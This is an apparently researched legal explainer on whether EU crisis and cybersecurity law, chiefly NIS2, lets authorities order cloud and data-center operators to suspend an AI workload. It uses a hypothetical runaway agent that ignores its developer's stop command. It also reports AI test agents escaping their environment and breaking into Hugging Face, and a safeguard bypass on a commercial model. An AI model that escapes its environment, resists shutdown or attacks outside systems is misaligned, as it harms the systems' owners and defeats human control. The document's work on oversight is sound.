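# Can EU crisis and cybersecurity law make cloud and data-center operators suspend services?

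## What would it mean to make a compute provider suspend service?

Most large AI systems run in data centers, often on servers that the developer does not own. A compute provider is a company that supplies computing capacity to others, either as a cloud service or as data-center space with power and cooling. Several EU laws for cyber incidents, shortages and other emergencies might apply to such companies: the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, the Digital Services Act with its crisis mechanism, the Chips Act with its emergency toolbox, and the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA). None of the four is an AI law, but any of them might, in principle, support a stop order. A stop order is a binding order from a public authority to suspend a workload, a service or a facility, for instance because an AI system running there is out of control.

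### Who can switch off what

A data-center operator that rents space to other companies, called a colocation operator, provides the building, power, cooling and network connections, while its tenants bring their own servers. It can cut power to a rack or a whole hall and unplug the network cables. Cutting the grid connection alone would not shut down the servers, because data centers have batteries and generators. The operator normally cannot see what a tenant's servers are computing, so it cannot stop one program and leave the rest running.

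A cloud provider rents out computing by the hour or second, on servers in its own buildings or in a colocation hall. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than 72% of the European cloud market, according to *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025). A cloud provider can shut down a single virtual machine, freeze an account, block its traffic or withdraw a product from a region. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes this kind of access control as deployable today, though customers can escape it by moving to a provider in a laxer jurisdiction, and it doesn't reach computers on a company's own premises.

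The AI developer trains the model and usually controls its weights, the numbers that make up the working model. It can disable the model in its own products, revoke access keys or tighten the filters around it. But to the cloud provider, the developer is just another tenant. The customer, who uses the model, can only stop its own jobs and withdraw the passwords and permissions it has handed over.

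These roles are hard to tell apart in practice. When Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began selling Claude Fable 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic, it offered the model through Amazon's own service, Bedrock, and through a platform on AWS that Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). An order addressed to "the operator of the service" would go to Amazon for Bedrock and to Anthropic for the other platform, even though the model and the cloud company are the same.

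### Three sizes of suspension

The smallest suspension stops one customer's workload, meaning the programs that customer runs and their data. Microsoft did something close to this in July 2025, when it suspended email and office software for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company that the EU had just sanctioned. It restored the services days later. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had specifically ordered either the suspension or the restoration.

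A larger suspension stops a service or a region (a provider's group of data centers in one area). Everyone who uses that service there loses it, whatever they were using it for. The largest closes a whole facility and takes offline the servers of every bank, hospital or web shop in the building. How the facility is shut down also matters. An abrupt shutdown of a process plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so the law requires an ordered sequence, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has dealt with halting escalators, chemical plants, trains and now AI. A data center carrying hospital systems plausibly needs the same care.

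Suspending a single workload does less damage than closing a whole data center, but it requires knowing which workload to stop, not just where the building is. Perez recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. An authority that wanted to stop the agents at their source during those four days would not have known whom to order to do so.

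Finding the hardware is also the first step in the emergency measures for a rogue AI that Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They consider switching the system off fairly straightforward technically if it runs only in data centers, but are unsure that anyone could do it if the system has spread to personal computers. So even a perfectly drafted stop order would work only in some cases, and the obstacle in the others may not be a legal one. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to stop the system. Cases involving agentic systems, which act through software tools with little supervision, mostly lacked the technical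 capacity.

### The Frankfurt case

Legal powers in the EU depend heavily on where each party is located, so this section uses a hypothetical with specific locations, the Frankfurt case. A colocation operator based in Germany runs a data hall in Frankfurt. Some of the servers in the hall belong to a cloud provider whose EU base is in Dublin. A developer in the United States rents some of these servers to run an AI agent and sells access to customers in several member states, including a Spanish bank and a Polish logistics firm. The hall's other tenants have no connection to these companies or the agent.

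An AI agent might start breaking into outside computers and opening accounts nobody asked for, then keep going after its developer sends the command to stop. The cloud provider could still end the workload, and the data-center operator could cut the power.

The locations in this case are ordinary. Frankfurt and Dublin are two of Europe's five established data-center hubs, and Ireland is the European base of the largest US technology firms, according to *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, by the law firm William Fry. Cloud contracts commonly let a provider suspend an account that endangers others, and most providers would probably use that right, which would leave little need for legal intervention. The case is harder if the provider hesitates because the evidence is thin, the developer is a valuable client, or it fears claims from customers who lose service. A public official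 then needs the power to order the suspension.

### The EU's institutions and types of law

That somebody could be in Berlin, Dublin or Brussels. A few terms are needed to tell them apart.

An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation, so national law is mostly what binds a company, and it can differ between Germany and Ireland.

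The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them itself. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, adopts laws, usually together with the European Parliament. Under some crisis laws, the Council also decides whether an emergency exists. Competent authorities, the national bodies that each member state designates to supervise and enforce an EU law, handle most everyday enforcement. When an existing law needs a binding decision on how to apply it, the Commission, or less often the Council, can adopt an implementing act. Neither can use one to give itself a power that the underlying law lacks. Under the EU treaties, national security remains each member state's own responsibility.

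### Six questions for each law

Whether a law could produce a stop order in the Frankfurt case comes down to six questions.

1. What triggers the power? A cyberattack, a shortage and a breach of a safety rule are different events, and a runaway AI system may be none of them.
2. Whom does it bind? A power over the developer is not automatically a power over the cloud provider, and one over the cloud provider may not reach the operator of the hall.
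3. What can it require? Many powers stop at demanding information, a repair or a plan.
4. Who decides? It may be a national authority, a court, the Commission or the Council.
5. How fast? An agent can do its damage in hours, while a procedure with hearings and votes can take weeks.
6. What happens on refusal? A fine months later punishes the provider but leaves the servers running.

The third question is easy to get wrong because much emergency law contains a power that resembles a stop order but has the opposite effect. In a shortage, a government wants companies to deliver, so it orders them to produce certain goods, serve a particular buyer first, or keep a service running. These orders impose a duty to supply, as opposed to a duty to stop, which forbids the activity.

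Suppose an authority could order the Dublin provider to reserve servers for hospitals. The order might displace some other customers, but the provider would choose which ones, or could use spare capacity instead. It would have complied once the hospitals had what they needed, even if the agent was still running on other servers. A power to compel supply therefore does not ensure that any particular workload ends. An authority also cannot simply treat that power as a power to order suspension, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and requires limits on Charter rights to have a basis in law (Article 52(1)).

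Cybersecurity law also favours keeping services running, since outages are among the main harms it exists to prevent. So does the Commission's newest proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act of 3 June 2026. As William Fry describes the draft, a foreign-controlled provider that wants to serve public bodies above the basic level would have to guarantee continuity of service and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. A provider in the Frankfurt case could therefore face pressure on the same night to keep the region running for a hospital and to shut the agent down. A narrower stop order would reduce the conflict between these demands.

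### The US order of June 2026

Nine days after the Commission presented that proposal, a government order took AI models offline worldwide, including in Europe. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

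The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the two models, but it did not strictly order a shutdown. Anthropic suspended both for all users because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The severity of the finding remained in dispute. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, spoke of a cyber weapon, while Anthropic saw a narrow trick that exposed minor flaws other public models could find too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later told Congress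 that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to comply. The government could act this fast because it used a letter informing one company that it needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once and skips the usual rulemaking.

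The legal basis was much weaker. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two stated grounds, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. It calls the use of either against remote access to a model novel. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. It argues that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never obtains the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say what the developer has exported. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique, and access returned on 1 July.

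The order bound the developer, Anthropic, and not a host. Amazon's cloud cut off both models because Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Amazon's status notice, which Pingoru copied in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Amazon posted the notice about four hours after the letter arrived. Amazon had supplied the evidence and carried out part of the withdrawal, but no order was addressed to it and no data center shut down.

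That route worked because Anthropic could still switch its models off. In the Frankfurt case the developer has lost that ability, so sending the developer a similar letter would achieve nothing unless the cloud provider in Dublin or the operator of the hall chose to help. An order would have to bind one of them directly to avoid depending on their goodwill. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia, found binding stopping requirements in only seven, and argues for an emergency power of this kind over infrastructure.

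## What can a NIS2 authority order a cloud or data-center operator to do?

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022), explicitly covers cloud and data-center companies and requires every member state to give a competent authority the power to issue them binding instructions. No article expressly allows the authority to suspend a service, but two provisions come close. The authority can suspend an operator's certification or authorisation, and it can instruct an operator to take measures against an incident. Suspending a certification or authorisation is nearly useless against a cloud provider, but an instruction is a more promising way to halt service, at least for a single workload.

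### Who falls under NIS2

Annex I of NIS2 lists the sectors that the EU regards as highly critical, such as electricity and hospitals. One of them is "digital infrastructure", which includes cloud and data-center providers. In the Frankfurt case, NIS2 therefore binds both the Dublin company, as a cloud provider, and the operator of the hall, as a data-center provider.

The American developer's position is less certain. AI developers are not on the list, but one that sells remote access to a model might count as a cloud provider, since the definition covers any digital service that gives on-demand access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. Under recital 35, a data center that a company owns and runs purely for its own purposes is not a data-center service. (Recitals are the numbered explanations in front of a directive's articles. They guide courts in reading the articles but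 cannot add to them.)

NIS2 also classifies providers by size, and it leaves out most small companies. A medium-sized provider, with roughly 50 to 249 staff, is normally an important entity. A larger one is an essential entity, which is supervised more strictly. A company with fewer than 250 staff still counts as large if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. The figures normally include those of its parent group, so a small Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company would usually be an essential entity.

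### What operators owe

Article 21 requires both classes to manage the risks to the systems they use for their operations or services, and to limit the impact of incidents on their customers and other services. They must take at least ten kinds of measure, including incident handling, business continuity, supply-chain security and access control.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the details for cloud and data-center companies. They must monitor and log activity on their systems, including network traffic and the use of computing resources where appropriate, and respond to alarms. Their written incident procedures must cover containment, to keep the consequences from spreading, eradication, to keep the incident from continuing or returning, and recovery where necessary. A cloud provider should therefore already be able to isolate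 or remove something harmful from its own systems if an authority orders it to. The regulation also requires backups, spare capacity and a plan for keeping the business running.

Article 23 also requires operators to report significant incidents to the competent authority or the national incident response team (CSIRT). The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The first two deadlines run from when the operator is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred, which could take some time to establish if the incident involves an AI agent whose behaviour nobody yet understands. The CSIRT or authority should reply within 24 hours where possible. If the operator asks, it should also suggest how to limit the damage, but the operator doesn't have to follow this advice.

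The reporting rules may soon change. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to route reports through a single EU-wide entry point, and ministers agreed their position on simpler cyber reporting on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A single entry point would change where a provider sends its report but would not give the recipient any new power to stop a workload.

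### The powers in Article 32(4)

An authority that suspects a problem at an essential entity can first investigate under Article 32(2). It can inspect premises, scan systems, demand data and documents, and order a special audit after a significant incident. These powers could help it identify which customer's machines are causing the problem, but they don't let it stop the problem.

Article 32(4) lists the enforcement powers that every member state must provide, and national laws can go further.

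| Point | What the authority can do | Use in the Frankfurt case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Warn an operator that it is infringing NIS2 | Puts the provider on notice, while the agent keeps running |
| (b) | Issue binding instructions, including on measures to prevent or remedy an incident, with deadlines; or order the operator to remedy a deficiency or infringement | The likeliest basis for a stop order |
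| (c) | Order an operator to cease conduct that infringes NIS2 | Works only if the provider itself is breaking the rules |
| (d) | Order an operator to bring its security measures or reporting into line, in a specified way and time | Could make the provider carry out its own containment procedure |
| (e) | Order an operator to tell customers about a significant cyber threat and how to protect themselves | Helps the provider's other customers defend their systems |
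| (f) | Order an operator to follow an audit's recommendations within a reasonable time | Too slow for an emergency |
| (g) | Appoint a monitoring officer for a fixed period | Gives the authority a watcher, with no control over the servers |
| (h) | Order an operator to publicise aspects of its infringement | Adds public pressure |
| (i) | Impose a fine, or ask a court or another body to impose it | Punishes afterwards |

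*NIS 2 Enforcement and Penalties*, a leaflet for companies from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, lists these nine powers and the two further sanctions in Article 32(5). None of the eleven is an order to suspend a service. This is weak evidence about how an Irish official would act, because the leaflet shortens point (b) to "Issue binding instructions" and leaves out the phrase about incidents, on which most of the argument for a stop order rests.

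### Suspending an authorisation that nobody needs

If measures under points (a) to (d) or (f) have had no effect, the authority can set the operator a deadline under Article 32(5). If the operator misses it, the authority can temporarily suspend a certification or authorisation that concerns some or all of the operator's services. Depending on national law, it may instead have to ask the issuing body or a court to suspend it. The authority can also request that the chief executive or legal representative be temporarily banned from managing the company. Both sanctions end once the operator has done what the authority required.

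Recital 133 allows the two sanctions only as a last resort, after the authority has exhausted the other relevant measures. The authority must also weigh whether the infringement was intentional or negligent and what the operator did to limit the damage. *Chapter VII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the enforcement articles, reproduces the recital in full.

Suspending an authorisation is on paper the toughest measure in NIS2, but it stops a service only if it is illegal to provide the service without that authorisation. An airline has to stop flying if it loses its operating licence, but a cloud provider has no equivalent licence that an authority could suspend.

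NIS2 does not require operators to get the authority's approval before they open for business. Under Article 3(4), they must register by sending the authority their name, contact details, IP ranges, sector and the member states they serve, so that it can keep a list. A company that fails to register breaks a rule, but it doesn't need permission to operate. Article 4 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 bars member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services, except under general schemes that don't specifically target such services. The ban covers cloud computing because NIS2 defines it as a "digital service", a term that refers to the same legal category.

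Under the European Commission's proposal to amend NIS2, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (January 2026), an airline falls under the jurisdiction of the member state whose authority granted its operating licence. Cloud and data-center providers have no such licensing authority, so they stay under the jurisdiction of the member state where they have their main establishment.

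The ban on prior authorisation may not cover the hall in Frankfurt, because housing other companies' servers is partly a physical business. Its operator needs a building permit and probably, depending on the size of its diesel generators, a permit for those too. Neither is a licence to provide data-center services, so an authority would struggle to use Article 32(5) to suspend either permit. Even if it suspended the generator permit, the hall would lose only its backup power, and the servers would keep running on electricity from the grid.

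Some providers hold certificates that an authority could suspend, but suspension would leave the agent running, because Article 24 does not forbid anyone to operate without a certificate. Under that article, member states can already require operators to use certified products and services, and the Commission can require whole categories of operators to obtain a certificate if it finds their security inadequate. The January 2026 proposal would let member states demand a certificate for an operator's overall "cyber posture". In each version, the certificate is a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 21. A provider whose certificate was suspended would have to prove its compliance by other means. It might be fined, and could lose customers who insist on the certificate.

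A member state could try to close this gap by making the certificate a condition of doing business. For a cloud service, that would closely resemble the prior authorisation that the E-Commerce Directive forbids.

The ban on the chief executive has even less direct effect, because a deputy can keep the servers running. It is useful as a threat, but it is slow to carry out because the authority has to ask a court or another competent body to impose it.

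### Could a binding instruction be a stop order?

Point (b) of Article 32(4) doesn't depend on a licence. An authority's instructions under it may cover "measures necessary to prevent or remedy an incident", which the directive doesn't list. If an intruder is spreading from a group of virtual machines and pausing them would stop the spread, pausing them is, in the ordinary sense of the words, a measure to prevent or remedy an incident.

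The Commission's regulation supports this reading. Containment and eradication often mean isolating a machine, disabling an account or deleting a program. An authority could combine points (b) and (d) to order the provider to carry out its own procedure, specifying how and by what hour. Recital 126 also refers to "immediate enforcement decisions" for cases where an authority knows of a significant cyber threat or an imminent risk. There would be little need for these if instructions could cover only paperwork and long-term repairs.

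The structure of Article 32 provides a good argument against reading the authority's powers much more broadly. EU lawmakers made suspending an authorisation a last resort, available only after the operator has missed a deadline. Those conditions would be pointless if an authority could immediately close an entire cloud service with a simple instruction.

Recital 133 also gives the reason for the caution, which is the effect of a suspension on the operator's activities "and ultimately on users". That reason applies fully to suspending a region or a facility, but less to suspending one workload.

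A wider order would also conflict with the rules on outages. Under the Commission's regulation, an outage is a significant incident if it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or a data-center service completely unavailable for any length of time. Scheduled interruptions don't count, but an emergency shutdown isn't really scheduled. If an authority told the Frankfurt operator to power down the hall, the operator might have to report the shutdown as a significant incident.

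An authority can probably instruct an essential entity about an incident without first proving an infringement. Point (b) mentions instructions about incidents separately from orders to remedy deficiencies and infringements. The parallel list for important entities, which authorities supervise only after signs of a breach, omits the incident wording. But this is an inference from the drafting, and a well-advised provider would contest it. Article 32(1) ties enforcement to the obligations in the directive, and recital 127 describes the powers as a response to breaches of the security and reporting duties. If the Dublin provider's security is flawless, it could argue that there is no breach to enforce against.

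The authority can also order a provider to cease infringing conduct under point (c). This sounds more like a stop order but is harder to use, because the conduct must be the provider's own, and renting servers to a developer who then loses control of an agent doesn't infringe NIS2. But a provider that knows of an incident on its systems and does nothing is arguably failing in its Article 21 duty to handle incidents, and the authority could order it to end that failure. In practice, this would amount to an order to contain the incident.

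The measure must be proportionate whichever point the authority uses, and under point (b) it must also be necessary. Article 32(7) requires the authority to consider, among other things, the damage, the effects on other services and the number of users affected. In the Frankfurt case, the provider could block the agent's outgoing traffic, freeze its virtual machines and keep a copy as evidence, or close the developer's account. An authority would have to explain why these steps were not enough before ordering the provider to withdraw a service from the region, and it would need a far better explanation before ordering the operator of the hall to cut power to every tenant. Point (b) therefore offers a plausible legal basis for stopping a workload, a weak one for suspending a service, and a very weak one for closing a facility.

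### Is a runaway agent an "incident"?

All of this assumes that there is an incident to prevent or remedy. Article 6(6) defines an incident as an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that network and information systems offer or make accessible. Some data or service must therefore have lost one of these four properties, but the loss need not involve a hacker or malice.

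Suppose the agent ignores its developer's command to stop but leaves everyone else's systems alone, and the developer's account still pays for the servers. Neither the cloud provider nor the data-center operator has an incident, since their services are working as they should. The developer might have one if the agent changed passwords to lock the developer out or altered files without permission, because the agent would then have compromised the integrity of the developer's system. If the agent only disregards a message, the argument that the developer has an incident is weak, because a program's bad behavior does not necessarily mean that someone has compromised the system.

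Point (b) also covers prevention, so the authority can act before any damage occurs. It would need evidence that an incident was coming, such as the agent probing outside networks or collecting stolen passwords, and loss of control alone isn't enough. An agent could do serious harm by trading shares or spreading false rumours against its developer's wishes, but if this didn't threaten the security of any computer system, NIS2 would offer no basis for stopping it.

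The case becomes much stronger if the agent breaks into the Spanish bank, because there is now an incident. However, the incident is at the bank, and the Dublin provider's own service is intact. Article 23 concerns incidents with a significant impact on the operator's own services, and most of the Commission's thresholds for cloud providers measure losses to the provider or disruption to its users. The provider may therefore have no duty to report the attack unless it could cause death or serious harm to someone's health. The authority might first hear of the attack from the bank.

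The power to give instructions is wider than the duty to report, because point (b) refers to "an incident" without saying whose. An authority could fairly easily defend an instruction to cut off servers that are attacking a bank. The provider might object that Article 21 protects the systems it uses for its own services, and that the attack threatens the bank's systems. The authority has the stronger argument, because the attacking servers are part of the provider's systems and Article 21 also requires the provider to limit the impact of incidents on "other services".

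If the agent escapes from its virtual machines into the provider's management software or another customer's data, there is little doubt that the provider has an incident of its own. The provider must report the incident as significant if a "suspectedly malicious" action compromised data related to the cloud service, however few customers it affected. The regulation requires only suspicion, and at first the provider would probably see just an intruder of unknown origin, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. The agent's action could therefore meet this test even though lawyers could debate whether software acting on nobody's instructions can be malicious.

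None of these versions is an incident at the data-center operator's own service, because the power, cooling and locks all still work. An instruction to that operator would rest entirely on an incident at another company, and would be hard to call necessary as long as the cloud provider could still end the workload itself.

### How fast an authority can act

An authority must give detailed reasons for an enforcement measure. Before adopting the measure, it must normally tell the operator its preliminary findings and allow a reasonable time for a reply. Article 32(8) makes an exception for "duly substantiated cases" in which waiting would impede immediate action to prevent or respond to an incident.

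As worded, the exception applies only to the time for a reply, so the authority still has to send its findings and reasons. It can send them with the instruction, perhaps in a few pages. It also has to show why the matter is urgent, and the exception again depends on an actual or expected incident. An authority worried about runaway agents in general, with no sign of a threat to any system, could not easily skip the hearing.

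A binding instruction could thus reach the Dublin provider within hours if the evidence were ready. Suspending a certificate would take longer, because Article 32(5) requires that an earlier measure has failed and that the provider has missed a deadline. The authority must set that deadline, though it can be short.

### What happens if the provider refuses

NIS2 relies mainly on fines. For an essential entity that breaches Article 21 or 23, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of its group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is €2 billion for a cloud group with a turnover of €100 billion, and €10 million for a data-center operator with a turnover of €300 million. For an important entity, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. In both classes, the percentage gives the higher amount once turnover passes €500 million. Member states can set higher maximums.

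These fines punish breaches of the security and reporting duties, and refusing an instruction is not automatically such a breach. But refusal counts heavily against the provider, because Article 32(7) classes a failure to remedy deficiencies after binding instructions as a serious infringement. Member states may also choose to introduce periodic penalty payments, which grow until the operator ends an infringement the authority has already established. These payments put more pressure on a provider that keeps refusing than a single fine months later.

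NIS2 doesn't let the authority switch off the servers itself. The authority can inspect the building, but the directive gives inspectors no right to log in to the provider's systems or unplug a rack. Whether officials could carry out a binding instruction in the provider's place depends on national law. These limits may not matter much for a provider that hesitates because it fears claims from customers, since a binding instruction gives it a legal duty to point to if a customer complains.

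### Smaller providers

An agent could also run on the servers of a medium-sized company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Such a company is normally an important entity, over which Article 33 gives the authority fewer powers. Supervision starts only when there is evidence or another indication of a breach. The authority can still issue warnings, binding instructions and orders to cease infringing conduct, and the hearing rule has the same exception for urgent cases. But it can't appoint a monitoring officer, suspend a certification or seek a ban on the chief executive.

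The more important difference is that the instructions for important entities under Article 33(4)(b) mention only deficiencies and infringements, not preventing or remedying an incident. An authority would have to argue that the company's failure to contain the agent breached Article 21. A breach would take longer to establish, and doing so may be impossible if the company has followed its procedures and disagrees with the authority about the danger.

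The January 2026 proposal could put more companies in this position. It leaves Articles 32 to 34 unchanged but would generally move "small mid-caps" from the essential to the important class. These are companies too big to be medium-sized but with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover. A data-center operator with 400 employees could then no longer be subject to the incident instructions. The Commission aimed to reduce the burden of compliance and supervision. Member states would have 12 months from the change's entry into force to apply it.

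### What the Critical Entities Resilience Directive adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), usually called the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, is the companion law to NIS2 for non-cyber risks such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. It required each member state to identify its critical entities by 17 July 2026, and these can include data centers and cloud providers. NIS2 contains no power over buildings, so this directive is a natural place to look for one.

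Article 8 of the Critical Entities Resilience Directive exempts critical entities in digital infrastructure from the directive's duties on operators and from its chapter on supervision and enforcement. EU lawmakers considered NIS2's duties at least equivalent to these, since NIS2 covers the physical environment of computer systems as well as the software. Member states must inform these operators that they have no obligations under the directive's main chapters unless national law provides otherwise.

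Identification still has one effect on stop orders. Under Article 3 of NIS2, a critical entity is automatically an essential entity, whatever its size. If Germany identified a small data center as critical because hospitals depended on it, the competent authority would gain all the powers in Article 32, including the power to issue instructions about incidents. The hospitals' dependence would also make it much harder to justify shutting the data center down. Article 8 allows member states to adopt stricter rules for critical digital infrastructure, so any broader power would have to come from national law.

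## Which country's authority can act against a provider based elsewhere?

NIS2 puts each cloud or data-center provider under the supervision of a single member state, and the location of its servers does not decide which one. In the Frankfurt case, Ireland supervises the Dublin cloud provider even though the agent runs in Germany. Germany can instruct the company that runs the hall, but it cannot use NIS2 against the cloud provider unless Ireland asks it to. It can ask Ireland to act, but at the start of December 2026 Ireland still had no NIS2 law to act under.

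Germany's other option is an exception in the E-Commerce Directive that lets a member state restrict an online service from another member state on grounds such as public security. In theory this is faster, but Germany's own law would have to provide the power to give the order.

### How NIS2 assigns a provider to a state

Most companies under NIS2 answer to the state where they are established. For cloud and data-center providers, which often serve the whole EU from one office, the European Union chose a different rule in Article 26. These providers answer only to the state of their main establishment, which depends on three tests, applied in order:

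1. In which member state does the provider predominantly take its decisions on managing cybersecurity risks?
2. If nobody can determine that state, or the provider takes those decisions outside the EU, where does it carry out its cybersecurity operations?
3. If that is unclear too, in which member state does it have the establishment with the most employees?

Under Recital 114, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the first test will typically point to the provider's central administration in the EU, and having servers in a country does not in itself amount to a main establishment there. Germany therefore can't claim jurisdiction over the Dublin provider just because the agent is running in Frankfurt.

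An American cloud company could easily take its security decisions at its headquarters in the United States. The second test would then apply, and Germany would be the supervisor if the company ran its European security operations from Munich. Ireland supervises the provider in the Frankfurt case only if the Dublin office takes the security decisions or, failing that, runs the security operations. During an emergency, a provider could dispute which country supervises it, so an authority would want to settle the question well beforehand.

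A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the member states where it offers services, and that state then has jurisdiction over the provider. Authorities can address the representative or proceed against the provider directly. If the provider appoints no representative, any member state where it provides services may take legal action against it for infringing NIS2.

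This rule might cover the American developer, if selling remote access to a model makes it a cloud provider. Its contracts with a Spanish bank and a Polish logistics firm probably count as offering services in the EU, although merely having a website that Europeans can open would not. If the developer had no representative, Spain and Poland could both act against it, and so could Germany if it had customers there. Action against the developer would not stop an agent that it can no longer control.

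### The company that runs the hall

The hall's operator is a German company that makes its security decisions in Germany, so Germany's competent authority, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), supervises it. If the operator is an essential entity, the BSI can give it binding instructions about incidents without asking anyone abroad, though an instruction to cut power to the whole hall would be hard to justify.

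Germany does not automatically have jurisdiction over a data center in Frankfurt, though. The main-establishment rule also covers data-center operators, and many large ones belong to international groups. Under recital 114, when a group carries out the services, the controlling company's main establishment counts as the whole group's. If a Dutch parent controlled the operator, the BSI might have to ask the Netherlands to issue an instruction about a building in Germany.

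Italy's cybersecurity agency reads the rule differently and looks at each legal entity separately, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *NIS2* (2026). Cloud and similar companies in Italy had to register by 28 February 2026 if they had not done so because a group company elsewhere took most of the cybersecurity decisions. Bird & Bird accepts that this approach appears to fit the directive but asks whether it suits services that are cross-border by nature.

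The Italian reading has good support in the text. Article 26 refers to an "entity", which Article 6 defines as a natural or legal person, and a recital can't change an article. If German courts agreed, a German subsidiary running the hall would be under the BSI's authority regardless of who owned it. The BSI might also gain direct authority over the servers if the cloud group held them through a German subsidiary that itself counted as a provider. But a provider that had organised its compliance around Dublin would surely contest this.

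Even where a group has a single supervisor, its subsidiaries may not be able to ignore local rules. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that customers and professional associations may press them to follow the NIS2 law of the country they are in. This pressure gives Germany some commercial influence over a provider, but no power to give it orders.

Telecom companies are an exception that might help Germany. Under Article 26, providers of public networks and communications services fall under the jurisdiction of each state where they provide services. Germany could therefore use NIS2 directly against the network operator that connects the hall to the internet, for example by instructing it to block the addresses the agent uses. That would interrupt the attack on the Spanish bank, but the agent would keep running. The operator could object that the incident was at another company.

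### What Germany can ask of Ireland

Article 37 requires authorities to help each other when a provider serves several member states or has its systems in a different state from its customers. Both descriptions fit the Dublin provider. The BSI could ask the Irish authority to inspect the provider, obtain information from it or take enforcement measures, which could include a binding instruction to stop the agent's workload. Spain's authority could make the same request if the provider had customers there.

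Ireland could also ask Germany for help. Under Article 26(5), a state that receives a request for mutual assistance may supervise and take enforcement measures against a provider that offers services or has systems on the state's territory. The BSI could then instruct the Dublin company directly, but only within the limits of the Irish request. If the two authorities were on good terms, it might be quickest for the BSI to prepare the evidence and Ireland to send a short request authorising it to act.

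A competent authority that receives a request for assistance may refuse it on only three grounds:

- It lacks the competence to provide the assistance.
- The assistance is out of proportion to its supervisory tasks.
- The request would harm its country's essential interests in national security, public security or defence.

Before refusing a request, an authority must consult the other authorities concerned. It must also consult the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, if one of the member states asks it to.

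These limits may not oblige Ireland to issue the order that Germany wants. Article 37 allows one authority to request enforcement measures, and separately requires the other to give assistance "proportionate to its own resources". Its examples of assistance are information requests, inspections and audits. An Irish official could therefore argue that Ireland must help with the investigation but can decide for itself whether to order a stop to a customer's workload. The official would in any case have to be satisfied that the order was necessary and proportionate, because the provider would challenge it in an Irish court.

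Article 37 also sets no deadline for a reply. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an authority has one month to answer a comparable request. If the authority provides no information in that time, the one that made the request can take provisional measures on its own territory. NIS2 has no equivalent rule, so a slow answer from the Irish authority would not give the BSI any new power.

If the evidence were ready and both authorities agreed, the Irish authority could plausibly instruct the provider within a day of the BSI's request. The BSI would have to explain the incident and identify the provider's machines. The Irish authority would have to check its jurisdiction, write its reasons and invoke the exception that lets it skip the hearing. If the authorities disagreed about whether the agent had caused an incident, the exchange could take weeks, and an agent that was copying itself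 to other servers might have left the provider's machines by then.

If the provider is known, the right authority should be easy to find, because ENISA keeps a registry of cloud and data-center providers that records their main establishments, contact details and the states they serve. National authorities can ask for access to it. The registry leaves out the providers' IP ranges, although national authorities collect them, so an authority that knew only the IP address an attack came from would have to identify the provider from public address databases or by asking its counterparts in other states.

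### Ireland has no NIS2 law yet

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2 into national law. Several of the countries that matter most for cloud services were very late.

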